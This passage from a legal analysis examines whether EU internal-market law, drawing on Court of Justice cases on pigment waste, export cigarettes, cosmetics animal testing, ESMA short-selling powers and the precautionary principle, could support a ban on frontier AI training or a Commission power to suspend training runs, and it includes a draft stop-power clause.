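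A training ban is harder to fit into this reasoning. The titanium dioxide directive did prohibit some waste completely, so defenders of a ban could argue that equalising production conditions can include prohibitions. But the directive regulated the waste and left the pigment lawful, so a manufacturer could stay in business by dealing with its waste differently. A training ban would equalise the cost of making frontier models in Europe only by stopping their production there.

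Another reason not to rely too heavily on this judgment is that nobody in the case doubted that the Community could adopt the directive. Both of the articles in dispute allowed it to act, so the Court could read the market article generously without giving the Community any new power over pigment factories. If Article 114 cannot support a training ban, the EU has no comparable article on AI safety to use instead, so a generous reading would extend the EU's powers.

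### The waste directive that only touched the market

On 11 June 1991, the day of the titanium dioxide judgment, the Commission lodged a very similar case, which it lost in March 1993. The Council had used the environment article for a 1991 directive on waste in general, and the Commission again wanted Article 100a. It argued, among other things, that common rules would reduce the cost advantage of industries in countries with lax waste laws, an argument that had just succeeded in the titanium dioxide case.

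In *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Communities* (1993), the Court rejected the argument. The directive required member states to reduce waste and dispose of it near its source, and allowed them to stop shipments that did not fit their waste plans. The Commission admitted at the hearing that the directive did not implement the free movement of waste. The Court accepted that parts of the directive, such as its common definition of waste, affected the internal market. But it held that Article 100a does not cover a law that has "only the incidental effect of harmonizing market conditions".

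The Court distinguished the titanium dioxide directive because it dealt with a single industry and aimed to end distortions of competition within that industry. The 1991 directive covered waste from any source and was mainly concerned with managing it safely. Weatherill cites the 1993 judgment for the general rule that the EU may harmonise national laws only where their differences harm the internal market.

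A training-only ban would resemble the titanium dioxide directive in scope, since it would cover one stage of production in one industry. Its aim would be closer to that of the waste directive, because its supporters want to prevent dangerous models from existing, and any effect on competition between European developers would be incidental. Drafters could state a competition aim in the law's first article, as the Council did in 1989. But the Court looks at a law's content as well as its stated aim, and the titanium dioxide directive changed relative costs because national waste rules already affected those costs. If no member state limited training, a ban would have no such differences to remove.

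### Cigarettes made for export

The case brought by British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco was a clearer example of a ban on production. A 2001 directive capped the yield of each cigarette at 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide from January 2004. The limits applied to cigarettes manufactured in the Community as well as those sold there. A factory in Britain could therefore no longer make stronger cigarettes, even for export outside the Community, though member states could delay the limits on exports until January 2007 at the latest.

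The companies argued that a ban on making cigarettes for export did nothing for Europe's internal market. Germany, Greece and Luxembourg agreed. According to *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), Germany argued that almost all cigarettes smuggled into the Community were made outside it, and that people smuggled them to avoid tax, a problem better border controls could address. Luxembourg said the danger of re-imports was purely theoretical and contradicted by the facts.

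The Court accepted much of this. It admitted that the evidence was not enough to measure the illegal trade in cigarettes made in the Community, that tax was the main motive for that trade, and that the manufacturing ban was not "aimed directly" at improving the internal market. It still upheld the ban, because an internal market law may include a prohibition meant to stop people circumventing its market rules. The Court had already allowed for such prohibitions in the tobacco advertising case, though the poster ban there did not qualify.

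The export cigarettes did qualify because they were the same product that the directive kept off the European market. If factories could go on making strong cigarettes, some would probably re-enter the Community or never leave it. The Court thought the directive could increase this risk, since smokers who could no longer buy their usual cigarettes legally might buy them illegally. It considered these foreseeable effects as well as the existing trade.

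The Court also found the ban proportionate. It accepted that the ban could not stop smuggling from factories elsewhere, but held that it was enough that the ban was likely to help limit the growth of the illicit trade. It considered border checks less effective than the ban, which stopped the diversion of European cigarettes at the source. Advocate General Geelhoed had also concluded that the internal-market power covered manufacture for export, as Agence Europe's *Advocate General Leenert Geelhoed proposes that Court rule that EU directive* (2002) reported.

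The same judgment limits how far this reasoning goes. The directive also banned words such as "light" and "mild" on packets, and the High Court in London had asked whether this ban applied to packets for export. The Court of Justice held that it did not, because the directive in principle covered only products meant for the internal market. The legislature had expressly extended the limits on tar and other substances to exports because of the danger of re-imports, but had not said that misleading packets posed the same danger. A combined ban would therefore need to expressly mention training for foreign sale or internal use, and explain how each could undermine the sales ban.

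### Animal tests for cosmetics

The EU legislature wanted to stop animal testing for cosmetics, much as supporters of a moratorium want to stop frontier AI training. Geelhoed (2005) explains in *French Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* that a 1993 amendment to the cosmetics directive was to ban the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients from January 1998. The Commission postponed the ban to 2000 and then to 2002 because too few alternative tests were ready.

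In April 2000 the Commission proposed replacing the directive's sales ban with a permanent ban on testing finished cosmetics on animals inside the EU. This was similar in structure to a training-only ban, since it would have forbidden an activity in the EU while allowing companies to sell products there that relied on the same activity elsewhere. The Commission based the proposal on Article 95 EC, now Article 114 TFEU, so it evidently thought the article could support such a rule, at least as part of a directive that already regulated cosmetics.

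The Council and Parliament restored the sales ban but disagreed over whether it should have fixed deadlines. They compromised in November 2002 and adopted the law in February 2003, with France voting against (European Parliament, *Cosmetic products*, 2003). Most of the starting dates come from the European Commission, and the last comes from a European Parliament summary (2013).

| Rule | Start |
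|---|---|
| No animal testing of finished cosmetics in the EU | 11 September 2004 |
| No animal testing of cosmetic ingredients in the EU | 11 March 2009 |
| No sale of cosmetics tested on animals, for most kinds of test | 11 March 2009 |
| No sale where the tests concerned repeated doses, reproduction, or how the body absorbs and disposes of a substance | 11 March 2013 |

The ban on testing finished products started four and a half years before the main deadline for the sales ban. Until then, a company that could no longer test a lipstick on rabbits in Paris might have tested it abroad and sold it in Paris. But the legislature had already decided to close this gap, so the early testing ban was a step in a larger scheme, not a separate law. A regulation replaced the directive in July 2013 and kept both bans.

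### How France's challenge ended

France asked the Court to annul the new bans, relying on legal certainty, the freedom to pursue a trade, the precautionary principle, proportionality and non-discrimination. ALAW's *French cosmetics challenge* (2023), a note from an animal-law association, adds that France also thought the sales ban incompatible with World Trade Organization rules. France did not argue that the legislature had used the wrong treaty article.

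Geelhoed, again the Advocate General, delivered his Opinion on 17 March 2005. European Voice called it damning and reported that he advised the Court to dismiss the case and order France to pay the costs.

On 24 May 2005, in *France v Parliament and Council*, the Court dismissed the action as inadmissible without considering whether the bans were lawful. The Court may annul part of a law only if it can separate that part from the rest. France had challenged the article that introduced the new bans but not the provision that deleted the old sales ban. Annulling only the article would have left neither the old ban nor the new ones in place. This would have changed the substance of the law, so the Court could not separate the article from the rest.

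So the case is sometimes less useful to defenders of a moratorium than its result suggests. The EU has banned a laboratory practice under its internal market power for more than twenty years, and the one government that voted against the law failed to overturn it. But France did not ask the Court to decide whether Article 114 was the right basis for the testing ban, and the Court has not confirmed that it was.

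A government challenging a moratorium could repeat France's mistake of contesting too little of the legislation. Suppose an amendment to the AI Act deleted the exclusion for research and development and inserted a training ban in a separate article. If the government challenged only the ban, the Court might decide that it was inseparable from the deletion and dismiss the case without ruling on Article 114. The government would be safer asking the Court to annul both.

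### Tests outside Europe and models trained abroad

The EU cannot forbid companies to test on animals outside the EU, so the sales ban has to deal with foreign tests. Some ingredients had been tested on animals outside the EU so that companies could sell cosmetics there. The European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, asked the English courts whether companies could also sell products with those ingredients in Europe.

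The Court ruled on 21 September 2016, in C-592/14, that the EU may keep cosmetics containing ingredients tested on animals outside the EU off its market if the company uses the test results to prove that the product is safe (*EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients*, press release, 2016). According to EUbusiness, the Court reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the ban by testing in third countries, which would seriously compromise the aim of promoting alternatives to animal testing.

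The cosmetics rules closely parallel a sales ban that keeps out a model Redmesa has trained in Texas. The link between the conduct abroad and the European sale is tighter for Redmesa, because a cosmetics company may be able to prove safety without its foreign test results, but Redmesa cannot sell its model without the training that produced it.

The ban on making cigarettes protected the ban on selling them, whereas the ban on selling cosmetics protected the policy against animal testing by keeping companies from avoiding it abroad. A combined ban on frontier AI would do both to some extent, since the training ban would stop European developers from making what they may not sell, and the sales ban would remove most of the advantage of moving to Texas. But C-592/14 concerned the meaning of the cosmetics rules, not their validity. If a moratorium's drafters presented its sales ban as protection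 for its training ban, they would invite the question of what gave the EU power over training. They would do better to follow the cigarette case and present the training ban as protection for the sales ban.

### How an unsold model might undermine a sales ban

If the sales part of a combined ban is valid, the training part must still be justified by a danger comparable to strong cigarettes made for export coming back into the Community. Three ways an unsold model could cause trouble seem plausible, and they differ considerably in how well they support a ban on training.

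The simplest is a leak. If the example model has 50 billion parameters in total, stored at two bytes each, it is a file of about 100 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can copy in less than a quarter of an hour. Even if Aubrac, the developer near Lyon, had no intention of selling the model, a thief or an employee could publish it, and anyone with suitable hardware could then offer it to European customers. Unlike smuggled cigarettes, which have to be moved carton by carton, one stolen model can supply any number of users, and an order to withdraw it would not recover all the copies.

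Opponents would reply that most frontier models come from outside Europe, so most leaks would too. Germany made the same argument about cigarettes, and the Court rejected it because a ban on European production could still help. But opponents could fairly say that the judgment rested on features of the cigarette market, which had an established illegal trade and smokers who were used to the banned product. For frontier models, the legislature would have to show that leaks were a real danger and that customers would use the leaked models. It would also have to explain why strict security rules for data centres were not enough. Unlike border checks on cigarettes, such rules act at the source, so the Court might find them a more convincing alternative.

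Access from abroad is the closest match to the export case. Suppose Aubrac trains its model near Lyon, keeps it on servers there and sells access only to companies in Brazil. A customer in Munich could buy access from one of those companies, or get it directly by pretending to be in São Paulo. The banned model would then be available in the EU, just as a strong cigarette made for export might end up in a Munich shop. Aubrac could check its customers' identities and block connections from Europe, but in the cigarette case the Court accepted that border checks may work less well than a ban on manufacture.

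This reasoning is much harder to apply to internal use, although internal use matters most to people who worry about self-improving AI. If the law forbids only placing a model on the market, Aubrac neither breaks nor evades it by using the model internally. An anti-circumvention clause can stop companies from evading a sales ban, but it cannot extend the ban to other conduct.

Drafters could first try to widen the market rule by forbidding companies to sell software or services they had made with a banned model. Inspectors usually cannot tell from a finished program which model wrote it, so a ban on training would be a practical way to enforce that rule. This argument works only with a very broad sales ban, which a hospital's software supplier could break without knowing. And if Aubrac used the model only to improve its own next model, the training would have only a weak connection to the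 market until Aubrac sold something.

An opponent might also object that the manufacturing rule in the cigarette directive was an addition to a law about cigarettes sold in Europe, while the training ban is the part of a combined ban on training and sales that its supporters care about most. But most leading developers are outside Europe, so in practice the sales ban would apply to nearly all frontier models, and the training ban only to the few that companies train in the EU. On objective factors, the combined ban could well be mainly about sales.

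A combined ban would therefore have a reasonable chance under the cigarette judgment if the training rule used the same threshold and dates as the sales rule, and if the preamble gave some evidence of leaks and resold access. The Court would not require precise figures, since it had none for cigarettes. But the judgment supports restricting only training that could plausibly lead to a banned model reaching people in Europe, so a developer that never let its model leave a secure site would have the best argument for an exemption.

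### A training ban with no sales rule to protect

This argument cannot support a ban that covers only training. The cigarette judgment concerned goods that nobody could "legally" sell in the Community, and the Court relied on that fact. Under a training-only ban, anyone could lawfully sell a model above the threshold in the EU, so a model that leaked from Aubrac's data centre onto the EU market would be a kind of product that Redmesa could already sell there openly.

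Defenders of a training ban might instead argue that it prevents circumvention of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to test them and reduce systemic risk, and a stolen model would reach users without a provider who performed those duties. A training ban would prevent this, but by forbidding the production of models that companies may sell if they comply with the Act. That would be like banning all cigarette factories because some packets might lack a health warning. The Court seems unlikely to accept such a ban as protection against circumvention.

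The titanium dioxide judgment would then be the main support, but only if national training rules differed, or were likely to, and noticeably changed the cost of producing models in different member states. The Commission's cosmetics proposal of 2000 would be a helpful example of official practice, but it would not help much in court because the legislature rejected that version and no judge examined it.

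A power to stop training runs is somewhat easier to justify under Article 114 if it enforces safety standards for training. Suppose the EU required developers to contain a model during training and allowed a regulator to suspend runs that broke the rules. The standards would equalise production conditions in the way the titanium dioxide judgment describes, and the power to suspend runs would make them effective. The judgment would give much less support to a power to stop compliant runs solely because a class of models had become too dangerous.

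### What the treaty says about research

Article 4(3) TFEU complicates any rule on training. It gives the EU power to carry out activities in research, technological development and space, in particular to run programmes, but using that power "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs". Research is therefore an exception to the usual pre-emption, so the EU can fund a programme on AI safety while France funds one to build the largest model it can.

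A moratorium adopted under the research power would be unlawful almost by definition, because it would prevent France from carrying out its programme. Under that power, the EU could only refuse to fund training above the threshold or attach a limit to a gigafactory it helped finance, and France could still pay for the run itself.

Defenders would answer that Article 4(3) restricts only the research power, whereas a moratorium would rest on the separate power in Article 114. This is the natural reading of the text. Opponents could reply, citing the tobacco advertising case, that the legislature may not use one article to avoid a limit in another. But Article 4(3) contains nothing as explicit as the health exclusion in that case, and even that exclusion did not prevent strict tobacco rules under Article 114.

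Article 114 is also the legal basis of Directive 2010/63 on animals used for scientific purposes, which covers basic research at universities and generally forbids experiments on great apes. The directive's preamble refers to trade in products whose development depends on animal experiments. Like the AI Act, the directive does not bind the Court as a precedent, but it makes it difficult to argue that Article 114 can never be used to regulate research.

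Article 4(3) therefore probably matters more as an argument about how to classify a moratorium than as a separate prohibition. It would hardly apply if the Court saw the moratorium as a rule for an industry that makes and sells models. If the Court instead saw it as a rule about which scientific questions people may investigate, the moratorium would fail the genuine-object test anyway, and Article 4(3) would confirm that the member states had kept that decision for themselves.

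### Is frontier training research or production?

A company that trains a hundred small models to learn which design works best is doing research in the ordinary sense. The large run usually comes later. By the time Aubrac reserves 10,000 chips for 35 days, it has chosen the design, prepared the data and set aside €16.8 million, and it expects the run to produce a usable model. This looks more like factory production. A compute threshold is useful here because it does not cover the small experiments.

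The comparison with a factory is imperfect. A pigment maker knows what the process will produce, while a developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. Companies may also run large experiments whose results they never intend to sell. And if a model is used mainly to help design its successor, it is both a product of one project and a research tool in the next.

However, training does not count as research merely because the developer uses the model internally. A factory that put all its pigment into its own paint would still be producing pigment, and the Court would probably also treat it as production if Aubrac trained a model and used it every day to write software for sale. The argument that training is production is weaker when the model's use is further removed from anything that reaches a customer.

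The cosmetics law suggests a way to draft around the Article 4(3) problem. It prohibited tests that companies carried out "in order to meet the requirements of this Directive", so it did not cover a university that studied the same substance for another reason. A moratorium could likewise cover only training for a commercial purpose, whether the developer planned to sell the model or use it to make other products. That would also tie the law more closely to the market.

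A university consortium could then train a model above the threshold to study how such models fail, if it published its findings but not the model. The exemption would make the moratorium easier to defend under Article 114, but exempt training could involve the same computation on the same chips as banned training, and a thief could copy the resulting model just as quickly.

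## The short-selling case: giving an EU body power to stop an activity

The EU's short-selling rules let an agency forbid transactions that break no other rule, and in 2014 the Court of Justice held that Article 114 supported that power. By contrast, a regulator that can only enforce safety standards cannot halt a training run that complies with them.

A short seller sells shares it does not own, intending to buy them later at a lower price. If it sells at €10 and buys at €8, it gains €2 a share before costs.

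Short selling is normally lawful, but many short sales at once can deepen a fall in prices. During the financial crisis, national authorities restricted short selling in different ways. The EU adopted *Regulation (EU) No 236/2012* (2012) under Article 114 to replace these restrictions with common rules, reasoning that member states would otherwise be likely to "continue taking divergent measures".

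### What ESMA may forbid, and when

The regulation leaves most decisions to national regulators. Article 28 also gives powers to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency whose main board consists of the heads of those regulators. ESMA can order traders to disclose their short positions, and can prohibit short sales or attach conditions to them.

The text that ESMA publishes allows this only in narrow circumstances. There must be a threat to the stability of the EU's financial system or the proper working of its markets, and it must extend beyond one country. National authorities must also have failed to deal with it adequately. ESMA must then consider how far its measure would reduce the threat, whether traders could avoid the measure by moving their business, and whether the harm to the market would be out of proportion to the benefit.

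If Spain bans short sales of a failing bank's shares but Germany allows them, short-selling can continue in Frankfurt, where the shares are also traded, and the price falls in Madrid too. Under the regulation, ESMA can give the German regulator its opinion that a ban is necessary. If the regulator disagrees, it must publish its reasons within 24 hours, and ESMA must consider issuing its own order under Article 28, which would override any earlier national measure.

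Before it acts, ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, but it does not need the Board's consent. It must normally give national regulators 24 hours' notice, with its evidence, and it must publish its reasons. The order applies only to transactions entered into after it takes effect, and it expires after three months unless ESMA renews it. Each renewal must meet the same conditions, but Article 28 does not limit the number of renewals. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, ESMA lowered the threshold at which traders had to report short positions. It renewed that order three times, so the order lasted about a year.

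### Why the Advocate General wanted Article 28 annulled

The United Kingdom had opposed Article 28 in the negotiations and sued in May 2012 (C-270/12). Three of its four arguments concerned the limits on giving power to an agency. The fourth was that Article 114 did not allow the EU to authorise individual decisions binding private parties whenever national authorities failed to act.

Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen agreed that Article 114 was the wrong legal basis, because he thought ESMA's orders neither contributed to harmonisation nor amounted to it. He had no objection in principle to an agency making binding decisions that did either, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013). If the German regulator refused to ban short sales and ESMA then banned them, ESMA would simply have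 replaced Germany's decision with its own. A qualified majority of ESMA's board could do this, as he noted in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, so regulators from other countries could outvote Germany's.

Jääskinen accepted that the EU needed to act, because one regulator's failure could distort banking in other member states, but he did not think this need was enough for Article 114. According to *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (Repasi, 2014), his opinion treats it as insufficient that short selling "affected" the functioning of the market. He proposed Article 352 instead, which requires every government's agreement. He thought this would allow more democratic input, because the Commission must also draw national parliaments' attention to proposals under that article.

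A government that had lost a vote on a stop power could take most of its argument from this opinion.

### Why the Court disagreed

The Court dismissed the British action on 22 January 2014. It had to decide whether Article 28 was a measure for approximating national laws and whether its object was the internal market.

The Court answered the question about approximation by letting the legislature choose the method, especially in technically complex fields. The legislature may leave harmonisation to an agency, particularly where decisions need specialist knowledge and a quick response. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Court's point that general rules alone "may not be sufficient to ensure the unity of the market". Article 114 therefore also covers measures on a specific product or class of products and, if necessary, individual measures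 concerning them.

The Court said less about the market aim. The regulation harmonised the rules on short selling to keep divergent national measures from obstructing the market, and Article 28 made national responses more consistent in exceptional circumstances. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the legislature intended ESMA's power to be a last resort.

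This hardly answers Jääskinen's objection that moving a decision from Germany's regulator to ESMA is not harmonisation. *The European Court of Justice selling us short?* finds the judgment disappointing because it is brief and does not fully engage with his arguments. Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, reads the judgment as unequivocal support for a broad view of the EU's powers.

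Repasi offers a better defence than the Court did. The regulation had already harmonised the rules on short selling, so in his view Jääskinen should have asked whether ESMA's power helped to apply those rules uniformly, not whether the power was itself harmonisation. This seems right, but it makes the emergency power depend on existing common rules. A power to stop training would need common rules on training beside it, and the AI Act currently excludes research and development before a model reaches the market.

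### The Meroni doctrine

The other British arguments began with Meroni, a case about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme to even out scrap prices. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments required under the scheme, and the Court ruled in its favour in 1958.

Under the Court's Meroni doctrine, an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can review their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate a discretion so wide that the recipient makes "actual economic policy", because responsibility for political choices would then pass to a body to which the treaties did not assign it. Pelkmans and Simoncini (2014), in *Mellowing Meroni*, support the principle but complain that governments and national regulators used it for years as an "excuse" to keep powers away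 from EU agencies.

The United Kingdom argued that ESMA had very wide political discretion. Both Jääskinen and the Court rejected this. Unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, ESMA was an EU entity that the legislature had created. The conditions in Article 28, the duty to consult and the three-month limit all confined its discretion, and the Commission could define more closely what counted as a threat. The Court concluded that the powers were "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. Jääskinen reasoned that the legislature had made the essential value judgments itself.

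The United Kingdom also cited *Romano*, a 1981 judgment holding that an administrative body may not adopt acts with the force of law. The Court replied that the treaty now expressly provides for challenges to agencies' general measures, so agencies must be able to adopt such measures. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) reads this as superseding *Romano*. An order suspending a whole class of training runs would therefore not be unlawful merely because it was general.

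### Dangerous products and an advisory agency

The Court had allowed individual emergency measures before. *Council Directive 92/59/EEC of 29 June 1992 on general product safety* (1992), adopted under the predecessor of Article 114, applied when a product posed a serious and immediate risk and member states disagreed about what to do. If one country had withdrawn a toy and another still allowed it, the Commission could require all member states to take temporary measures. These lasted up to three months, and the Commission could extend them.

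In *Judgment of the Court 9 August 1994* (1994), usually called *Germany v Council* (C-359/92), Germany argued that a power to harmonise laws did not include deciding individual cases in place of national authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Germany on both legal basis and proportionality. The Court's statement that Article 114 covers individual measures on products comes from this case.

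*Germany v Council* is in some ways a closer precedent for a power to stop an activity than the ESMA judgment, since the Commission took the decision and the danger was to people's safety. But the directive dealt with products that companies had placed on the market, and it did not allow the Commission to close a factory. The Commission's decision bound the member states, whose authorities then acted against the seller.

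The ENISA case (C-217/04) concerned an agency the EU set up in 2004 to advise on network and information security. The United Kingdom argued that creating an agency was not harmonisation. In 2006 the Court upheld the use of the market article. It held that the legislature may create a body to support harmonisation through "non-binding supporting and framework measures", provided that the body's tasks are closely linked to the laws the EU is harmonising.

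ENISA could not issue binding orders, so the ENISA judgment would support an AI agency that tests models and publishes advice, but not one that stops training. The short-selling judgment extended the same reasoning to binding orders. The agency's powers would still need a close link to harmonised rules, which is a good reason to put common training standards in the same law as the power to stop training.

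### A stop power for the AI Office

The Commission can already have a model withdrawn or recalled, but it has no clear power over a training run in progress. A clause modelled on Article 28 might read as follows:

1. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, may order a developer to suspend a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU. It may also order all developers to suspend a defined class of such runs.
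2. It may do so only if the training creates a serious and imminent risk of loss of control or a large-scale cyberattack, with significant effects on the internal market in more than one member state. Neither the developer nor a national authority must have reduced the risk adequately.
3. The Commission must rely on test results or incident reports concerning the model, an earlier version of it or a closely comparable model. It must consult the panel of independent scientific experts that advises the AI Office.
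4. It must consider whether a milder measure, such as stronger containment, would be enough, whether the developer could simply move the run, and whether the cost would be out of proportion to the benefit.
5. It must hear the developer and give national authorities 24 hours' notice, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the order. It must publish its reasons, apart from trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
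6. The order lapses after three months. The Commission may renew it on a fresh assessment of the evidence if the same conditions still hold, but the total may not exceed twelve months.
7. The developer may challenge the order before the General Court, and the Commission must disclose to it the evidence it needs to do so.

Unlike Article 28, which lets ESMA act only on future transactions, the clause covers activity already under way. This matters because Aubrac's example run near Lyon lasts 35 days, and the alarming evidence might well appear on day 20. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so Aubrac could later resume a stopped run from the last copy.

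A suspension would still be expensive. At €2 per chip-hour, Aubrac's 10,000 reserved chips cost

10,000 × 24 × €2 = €480,000 a day,

or €43.2 million over 90 days. That is more than two and a half times the cost of the run itself, though Aubrac could presumably use the chips for smaller jobs in the meantime. The initial order might need to be much shorter than three months, at least where the Commission was suspending a single run while it checked one test result.

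Article 28 has no equivalent of the twelve-month ceiling. Without that ceiling, the Commission could suspend all training above the threshold and keep renewing the order, which would give the EU a moratorium that Parliament and the Council never voted for.

The trigger for suspending training is harder to define than the trigger for ESMA's powers. A financial regulator can observe falling prices, but the AI Office would often have to predict what an unfinished model will be able to do from tests of that model or a similar one, and experts might disagree about how to interpret the results. If the law required only "evidence of unacceptable risk", a court would have few criteria for reviewing a suspension order. The Commission could specify in advance which tests it would use and what results would justify a suspension, much as it can define financial threats in more detail under the short-selling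 rules.

Aubrac could challenge an order in court more easily than it could challenge legislation, even if the order covered a whole class of runs. If the order took effect without further implementing measures, Aubrac would have to show only that the order concerned it directly, not that the order singled it out. EU courts usually give the Commission some leeway on technical assessments, but they check whether the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. The order would probably lapse before judgment, so Aubrac would depend mainly on interim relief.

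### The Commission as the decision-maker

The Meroni doctrine is less of an obstacle to the AI Office than it was to ESMA. Griller, in *The European institutional setup on financial regulation*, describes it as a limit on the Commission delegating powers to other bodies. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its orders would be the Commission's own. Parliament can dismiss the Commission, and the treaties expressly allow the legislature to give the Commission powers to implement EU law.

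The legislature would still have to settle the essential questions itself. In 2012 the Court annulled a Council decision on patrolling the EU's sea borders because it contained political choices that only the legislature could make. Whether to create a power to stop training, for which dangers and for how long, would surely be such choices, but deciding whether a particular training run met the conditions would not be.

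Governments might also want some control. When the Commission uses implementing powers under Article 291 TFEU, a committee of member-state representatives normally supervises it. Repasi thinks that, under the 2014 judgment, Article 291 doesn't cover powers given to an EU body, including the Commission, to use in clearly defined cases. A cautious drafter would probably provide for the committee anyway, because an urgent procedure lets the Commission act first and consult the committee within 14 days.

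A fair objection to giving the Commission this power is that the Court relied partly on the professional expertise of ESMA and the national regulators, whereas the Commission is a political institution that also promotes the planned gigafactories. It might hesitate to stop a training run in one of them, or be too quick to stop a competitor's. An independent agency would reduce that worry, but the Meroni limits would then apply in full.

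### Is there a market to protect?

The market aim in the ESMA judgment is the hardest part to apply to AI training. A short sale is a transaction on a market, and ESMA may forbid it when it endangers that market. In the example of the failing bank, Spain's ban did not work because traders could sell the same shares in Frankfurt. If Denmark suspended a training run, the developer could likewise move it to France, and a model that escaped there could harm people in Denmark. But preventing that harm is a matter of security, and the trade in AI models might be working well. Jääskinen's distinction between a need for EU action and a need for harmonisation would therefore apply more strongly to AI training than to short selling.

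Defenders could point to the trade in computing power, since a suspension in one country but not another would send data-centre customers to the country without one. But this would hurt data centres more than developers, as would differing national limits on training sites. The argument also does not cover a company that trains on its own chips.

They could also argue that an escaped model might damage other markets. The AI Act already ties systemic risk to a significant impact on the EU market, and an attack that disabled payment systems or cloud services would certainly have such an impact. The model clause uses this idea in its trigger. But earthquakes and epidemics also disrupt trade, and a rule is not necessarily an internal-market law just because it targets something that seriously affects the market.

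The difference in national practice is just as much of a problem. Member states had restricted short selling in different ways before the EU acted, but none is known to have suspended a training run. An EU law could give national authorities the power to stop training and let the Commission intervene when they disagreed. This would copy the structure of the short-selling regulation, but a court would notice that the EU itself had created the differences it claimed to prevent.

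Tying the orders to sales would help more. The EU could amend the AI Act to set common safety standards for training any model that a company intends to sell in the EU, and to bar a model from the market if its developer has ignored a stop order. Redmesa, the developer in Texas, would then have a reason to obey, and the order would work partly as a condition of sale. The Court could treat the order much like the emergency measures in *Germany v Council*, except that the Commission would intervene before the product was finished.

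An order to stop Aubrac from training a model purely for its own use would remain much harder to defend. The Commission might show that the model was likely to leak or that Aubrac planned to resell access to it, and either would at least connect the training run with the European market. If its only evidence was that the model could help design a dangerous successor, the ESMA judgment would support the form of the order, but the Commission would still need a reason related to the market for making it.

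## Antibiotics, pesticides and e-cigarettes: what the precautionary principle allows

Supporters of a moratorium usually argue that by the time anyone can prove frontier AI dangerous, it may be too late to act. EU law accepts a version of this argument. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before they know for certain whether it exists or how large it is. But the principle only governs how the EU uses powers it already has, so it cannot provide a legal basis for a moratorium that fails the genuine-object test.

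### Where the principle comes from

Article 191(2) TFEU requires EU environmental policy to be based on the precautionary principle. The power to adopt environmental laws comes from Article 192. The EU courts have extended the principle to health, and in a 2002 case on slimming drugs the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) described it as a general principle that also covers safety. The inclusion of safety matters for AI because a model that escapes its developer's control is not obviously a threat to health or the environment.

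Article 114(3), on a high level of protection, links the precautionary principle to Article 114. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a judgment on electronic cigarettes, the European Court of Justice held that once the legislature knew of serious scientific information about possible risks from a fairly new product, it "was required to act in accordance with the precautionary principle". The Court cited Article 114(3) among its reasons.

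Even that duty applies only within the EU's powers. If every AI scientist in Europe agreed that training above some threshold was unsafe, the EU could defend a very strict rule, but a training-only ban would still have to pass the genuine-object test. In each of the cases below, the institutions' power to act came from a source other than the precautionary principle.

Under the Commission's communication of 2 February 2000 on applying the principle, a precautionary measure should be proportionate, treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. The authority should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and should review the measure as the science improves. It may also decide who has to produce the missing evidence. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, describe three stages in the courts' approach. The authority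 identifies a possible harm, assesses the risk and, if the risk exceeds what society will accept, chooses a measure. Scientists do most of the risk assessment, but deciding how much risk society will accept is a political choice.

### Pfizer and the unconvinced committee

Farmers used to mix small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into feed to make healthy animals grow faster. Bacteria in the animals could become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. Doctors were keeping related drugs in reserve for infections resistant to other antibiotics, and those drugs might then stop working.

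Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in January 1998 and sent its evidence to the Commission. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the evidence and saw no immediate risk to public health. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew the EU authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, using a power in the directive on feed additives.

Pfizer, the only producer, asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban until it had ruled. The court's president refused because he could not rule out the risk and because health outweighed the company's economic interests, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The final judgment came more than three years later. A developer that asked to suspend a moratorium would probably be refused too.

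A press release reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reports that Pfizer and Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics, accused the institutions of demanding "zero risk" and acting out of political expediency. The Court of First Instance ruled against both companies. In *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), it accepted that no product is free of risk and that an authority may not ban something merely because nobody can prove it safe, but it did not require the authority to have conclusive evidence of harm.

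The case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes the Court as ruling that a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that has not been scientifically verified. The scientific data available when the measure is taken must adequately support the claim that a risk exists, even if they do not settle whether the risk is real or how large it is.

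Under *Pfizer*, the severity of a harm affects how much risk society should accept, but the risk itself must have some scientific support. This rules out a common argument for stopping AI training runs. Suppose someone guesses that a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the EU, and multiplies that by 450 million people to get 45,000 expected deaths. If the 1 in 10,000 has no scientific support, the 45,000 is conjecture too.

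The Court also let the Council depart from its own scientific committee's opinion, because political responsibility rests with the institutions that the committee advises. An institution that does so must give scientific reasons of at least the same standard as the opinion. The Council could point to evidence of how resistance spreads, including a new Danish experiment in live rats. It could also point to the committee's own recognition that resistance was a serious concern, and the two disagreed mainly about whether to wait.

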